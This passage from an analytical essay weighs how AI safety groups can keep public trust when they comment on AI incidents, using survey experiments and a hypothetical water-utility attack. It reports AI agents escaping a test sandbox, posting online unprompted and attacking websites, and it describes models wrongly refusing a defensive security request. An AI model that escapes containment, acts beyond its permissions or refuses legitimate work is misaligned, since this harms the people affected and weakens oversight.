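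The groups have less to gain than the companies, but they do raise money. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading that accusation, but he accepts that many well-funded groups are promoting the message about AI risk. Readers can therefore confirm part of the charge. A group can at least avoid putting a donation link under its statement. Senator Murphy was criticized for doing that, and some of his defenders partly accepted the complaint.

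An earlier warning could help a group by showing that it didn't invent the danger after the incident, or hurt it by showing that it had its explanation ready before the incident. Alexander points out that Yoshua Bengio, an academic who helped invent modern AI, became an activist in 2023. But honest and opportunistic groups would both have warned in general terms for years, so a general warning does little to tell them apart.

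A specific prediction that could have failed is more useful for building credibility. Digital Spirits reports that in April 2026 Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview breaking out of an isolated test environment and posting on public web pages without instruction. Few people noticed the description, which was deep in a 244-page document. If a safety group had publicised it then and predicted a similar escape that reached another company, people would have had much better reason to listen to that group in July.

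### What experiments with AI warnings have tested

Researchers have shown that warnings about AI can change people's opinions of the technology, but they have not tested how the warnings affect opinions of the person giving them.

The most careful study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the researchers asked 97 Americans for their views before and after reading extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Readers came to think that AI was worse for society and that safety testing was less effective. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for testing. Anything above 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

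The result was inconclusive on losing control of AI, the subject closest to misalignment. Readers were also no more likely than before to hold developers responsible for harm. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they had been asked to think about AI.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI systems, half of them in wording that made the systems sound human. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Heidy Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue" after the Hugging Face attack. A headline with that word may be misleading, but one exposure to such language probably changes few readers' beliefs about AI. The study can't show whether readers think less of a campaigner who uses it.

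People who know little about AI risk seem to change their views most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People changed less the more familiar they already were with the subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so television viewers might react quite differently.

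People find concrete warnings more compelling than abstract ones. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages might still have persuaded people on their own. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

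An incident can turn an abstract warning into a concrete one. Engagious had expected that a script could introduce catastrophic risks credibly by starting with familiar worries, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. That wasn't enough until the company added the Hugging Face story between the two. The story was still new to most participants in those sessions, more than three weeks after OpenAI's admission, so its effect didn't depend on anyone having explained it in the first few days.

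### The case for speaking at once

Attention to AI incidents can disappear quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The report made front pages, but Digital Spirits found that the urgency was gone within a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

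Some people who study these systems doubt that a better opportunity will come. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the independent report about the Hugging Face attack, wrote that future rogue agents could hide their tracks better, that AI companies could cover up problems, and that she was "not sure that we will get such a clear warning shot".

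The attention argument is weaker for the 2026 incidents, though, because a group that missed the first week had several more chances to speak. The Nation lists further disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and attacks by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a code repository that many software developers use. Public concern about AI as a political issue was also higher in September and October than in August.

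A better reason to speak quickly is that others will explain the incident first if safety groups wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes one such case. Hugging Face reported that leading American models had refused to help it respond to the attack because their safeguards misclassified its request as hacking, so it had turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Its chief executive shared commentary that described the Chinese model as a heroic defender. But the model only went through the records after the attack had succeeded, and it failed to identify the culprit. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought that the economist Tyler Cowen had accepted this favourable account of the Chinese model and had also taken the limited damage as a sign that AI hacking wasn't so dangerous.

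Companies also organised around that version. Platformer reports that a new industry alliance presented open models as safety tools while governments were under pressure to limit them. An AI safety group that waited for the technical report would have left this argument unanswered for weeks.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) call for an immediate halt to more capable AI, argues that an incident would produce action only if people notice it, blame AI for it, and respond by wanting to restrain AI development. Any of these steps can fail. After police robots hurt someone, the public might blame the police or the manufacturer. After a cyberattack, governments might buy more AI for defence.

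Silence can also look like doubt, as it did to the listeners in the illustration with assumed numbers. Several AI safety writers reject the hope that an incident will persuade people without advocates' help. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls this hope a "fantasy of easy, free support". *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, says even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might bring a minimal response or one that makes matters worse.

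Groups may also stay quiet because they fear blame. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected to be called alarmist and held responsible for wasted resources if nothing happened. If campaigners feel the same fear, they will sometimes protect their reputation at the public's expense. The studies measured what potential warners feared, so the actual penalty for a false alarm could be smaller than they expected.

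### The case for waiting

The first account of an incident is often incomplete. In late July 2026, OpenAI warned that "speculative details" were circulating and said it would publish a technical report in the coming weeks, according to *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*. OpenAI stood to benefit from asking for patience, but some of the early details turned out to be wrong.

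The corrections mostly made the incident look worse, so campaigners who had raised the alarm early came out of it well, but they can't count on that happening again. The main AI-assisted attacks that Digital Spirits describes from the previous winter include one by a state hacking group and one by an unidentified attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies. A group that blamed misalignment after every such report would have been wrong about both.

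A safety group would probably lose more credibility by making a wrong claim than by making a cautious one. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that either sounded certain or acknowledged uncertainty. Both groups then learned something that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the communicator and intention to get vaccinated both fell more among those who had read the certain version. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to take precautions when officials issued weather warnings.

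Governments and weather forecasters speak about many things, so people can overlook an error on one subject. A mistake by a group known for a single warning is harder to overlook, and opponents will use it to discredit the warning itself. This claim about single-warning groups is an inference, since the experiments did not compare them with speakers who cover many subjects.

Campaigners may also misjudge the evidence because so much seems to be at stake. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that researchers who think the risks are very high may emphasise ambiguous evidence, consciously or not, to encourage precaution. It suggests deciding how to respond to an ambiguous incident in advance, before panic and motivated reasoning set in. This is a good idea and would take little effort. A group that had already published what it would count as misalignment could respond within hours without seeming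 to fit its answer to the event.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* says an incident must look as though AI caused it, but that it is "not critical that AI was actually responsible". This may be right about how public opinion works, but a group that adopted it as a rule for assigning blame would deserve the charge of exploitation.

### One incident and three statements

An AI agent could shut down a water company's pumps without anyone outside the company knowing why. Campaigners faced similar uncertainty in July 2026, when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota and nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

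An AI safety group has three options the next morning:

- It can say "This was misalignment."
- It can say: "An AI agent shut down the pumps. We don't know whether anyone told it to. If the records show that it did this as a way to finish some other task, that is misalignment. Whatever they show, the agent could reach the controls without a person's approval, and no water company should allow that."
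- It can say nothing.

A month later, investigators report one of three findings. The agent may have shut down the pumps to finish an unrelated task, which is misalignment. A criminal may have told it to shut them down, which is misuse. Or engineers running a drill may have connected it to the real pumps by mistake, in which case the agent did what they asked.

The table gives the likely change in each audience's trust in the group from before the incident to after the finding. All entries are judgements based on analogy.

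| Statement | Finding | Supporters | Opponents | People with no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This was misalignment" | Misalignment | Small gain | Little change | About even |
| "This was misalignment" | Misuse | Some loss | Small loss, from a low start | Large loss |
| "This was misalignment" | Misconfigured test | Small loss | Small loss, from a low start | Some loss |
| Conditional statement | Misalignment | Small gain | Little change | Small gain |
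| Conditional statement | Misuse | Little change | Little change | Little change or small gain |
| Conditional statement | Misconfigured test | Little change | Little change | Small gain |
| Nothing | Misalignment | Some loss | Little change | Little change |
| Nothing | Misuse | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Nothing | Misconfigured test | Little change | Little change | Little change |

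#### People with no view

With this audience, a group risks more than it could gain by confidently blaming misalignment. In the earlier illustration, the group was no better off when it was right, and it lost most of its trust when it was wrong. A wrong claim should do less damage if the cause turns out to be a misconfigured test rather than misuse, because the people who built or ran the system would still be at fault and the group had at least pointed in their direction.

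Research on uncertainty supports the conditional statement. Stedtnitz et al. ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Telling people that a vaccine's effectiveness lay within a range did not reduce their belief in the figures or their willingness to take it. When the outcome was worse than expected but still within the range, people who had heard the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. In an interview in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the researcher Charlotte Dries discussed similar findings about trust in a health authority.

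How the group expresses its doubt matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that saying there was some uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did, and in one of two studies it also lowered trust in the source. A group can't put a numerical range on a cause, but it can name the missing fact (whether anyone gave the order) and say which records would supply it. This ought to preserve trust better than a general disclaimer, but nobody has tested it.

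Saying that a safeguard was missing "whatever they show" is risky because it resembles what Kyle Wingfield complained about in gun control advocates, that they propose the same remedy after every shooting. It is a good answer only if the remedy would have helped in all three cases. Requiring human approval before an agent touches the pump controls would have stopped the agent acting on its own, made the criminal's work harder, and caught the engineers' mistake. A demand to pause the development of all advanced AI would fit the first finding much better than the other two, so a group that added it would lose most of the statement's benefit.

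The conditional statement is also harder to report. Digital Spirits argues that the Hugging Face attack got officials' attention partly because it made a good story and the companies said it mattered. Journalists may quote the group that blames misalignment and leave out the one that explains what would count as evidence. People who never hear a careful statement won't trust the group more for making it.

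#### Supporters

The main danger with supporters is silence, particularly if the investigation finds misalignment and they wonder why the group said nothing about the problem it exists to warn about. Signatures on gun control petitions surge after heavily covered shootings, which suggests that supporters want something to do. Calling for a specific safeguard gives them something to support, so the conditional statement should lose few of them.

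In practice, a confident claim that proves wrong should damage a group's credibility less with supporters than with strangers, because supporters have other reasons for their opinion and may put the error down to haste. In the illustration, trust fell slightly more for the listener who had trusted the group most, because the illustration treated an error as evidence of dishonesty. This is the least certain column in the table.

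#### Opponents

Opponents are unlikely to change their minds much whatever the group does. A 2024 post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, cites a forecasting study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The strongest point of disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to only 1%. If evidence that strong would hardly change their minds about the danger, they are unlikely to think much better of a group for correctly blaming misalignment for an incident at a water company.

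*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives AI safety groups a little reason to be open about their doubts. It reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, using subjects that included climate change and immigration. People's existing beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the stated uncertainty. Opponents should therefore be no more likely than supporters to treat an admission of doubt as weakness, though they may still quote it.

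### When blaming misalignment early is worth it

The answer depends mainly on what the developer has already admitted and on how partisan the subject has become.

- If the developer has said that its system acted in a way nobody intended, a group can call it misalignment on the first day at little cost. Confidence in this is moderate. It rests on one case, the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI later used the same word and polls showed no swing against regulation, though nobody polled trust in the groups.
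- If nobody knows the cause, naming misalignment will on average lower trust among people with no view. Confidence is moderate about the direction and low about the size, because the best evidence comes from vaccine announcements.
- If nobody knows the cause and the group can name a safeguard that would have helped in every plausible case, the conditional statement is better than either a confident claim or silence. Confidence is low to moderate. The research on uncertainty supports it by analogy, but no experiment has compared the three.
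- If the group has no such safeguard to propose, waiting for the first technical findings costs little with anyone except supporters. Confidence is low.

These answers assume that Republicans and Democrats will keep judging AI safety groups in roughly the same way. If AI safety becomes as partisan as climate change, even a careful early statement could hurt a group's credibility with Republicans, and its wording would mainly affect how everyone else sees the group.
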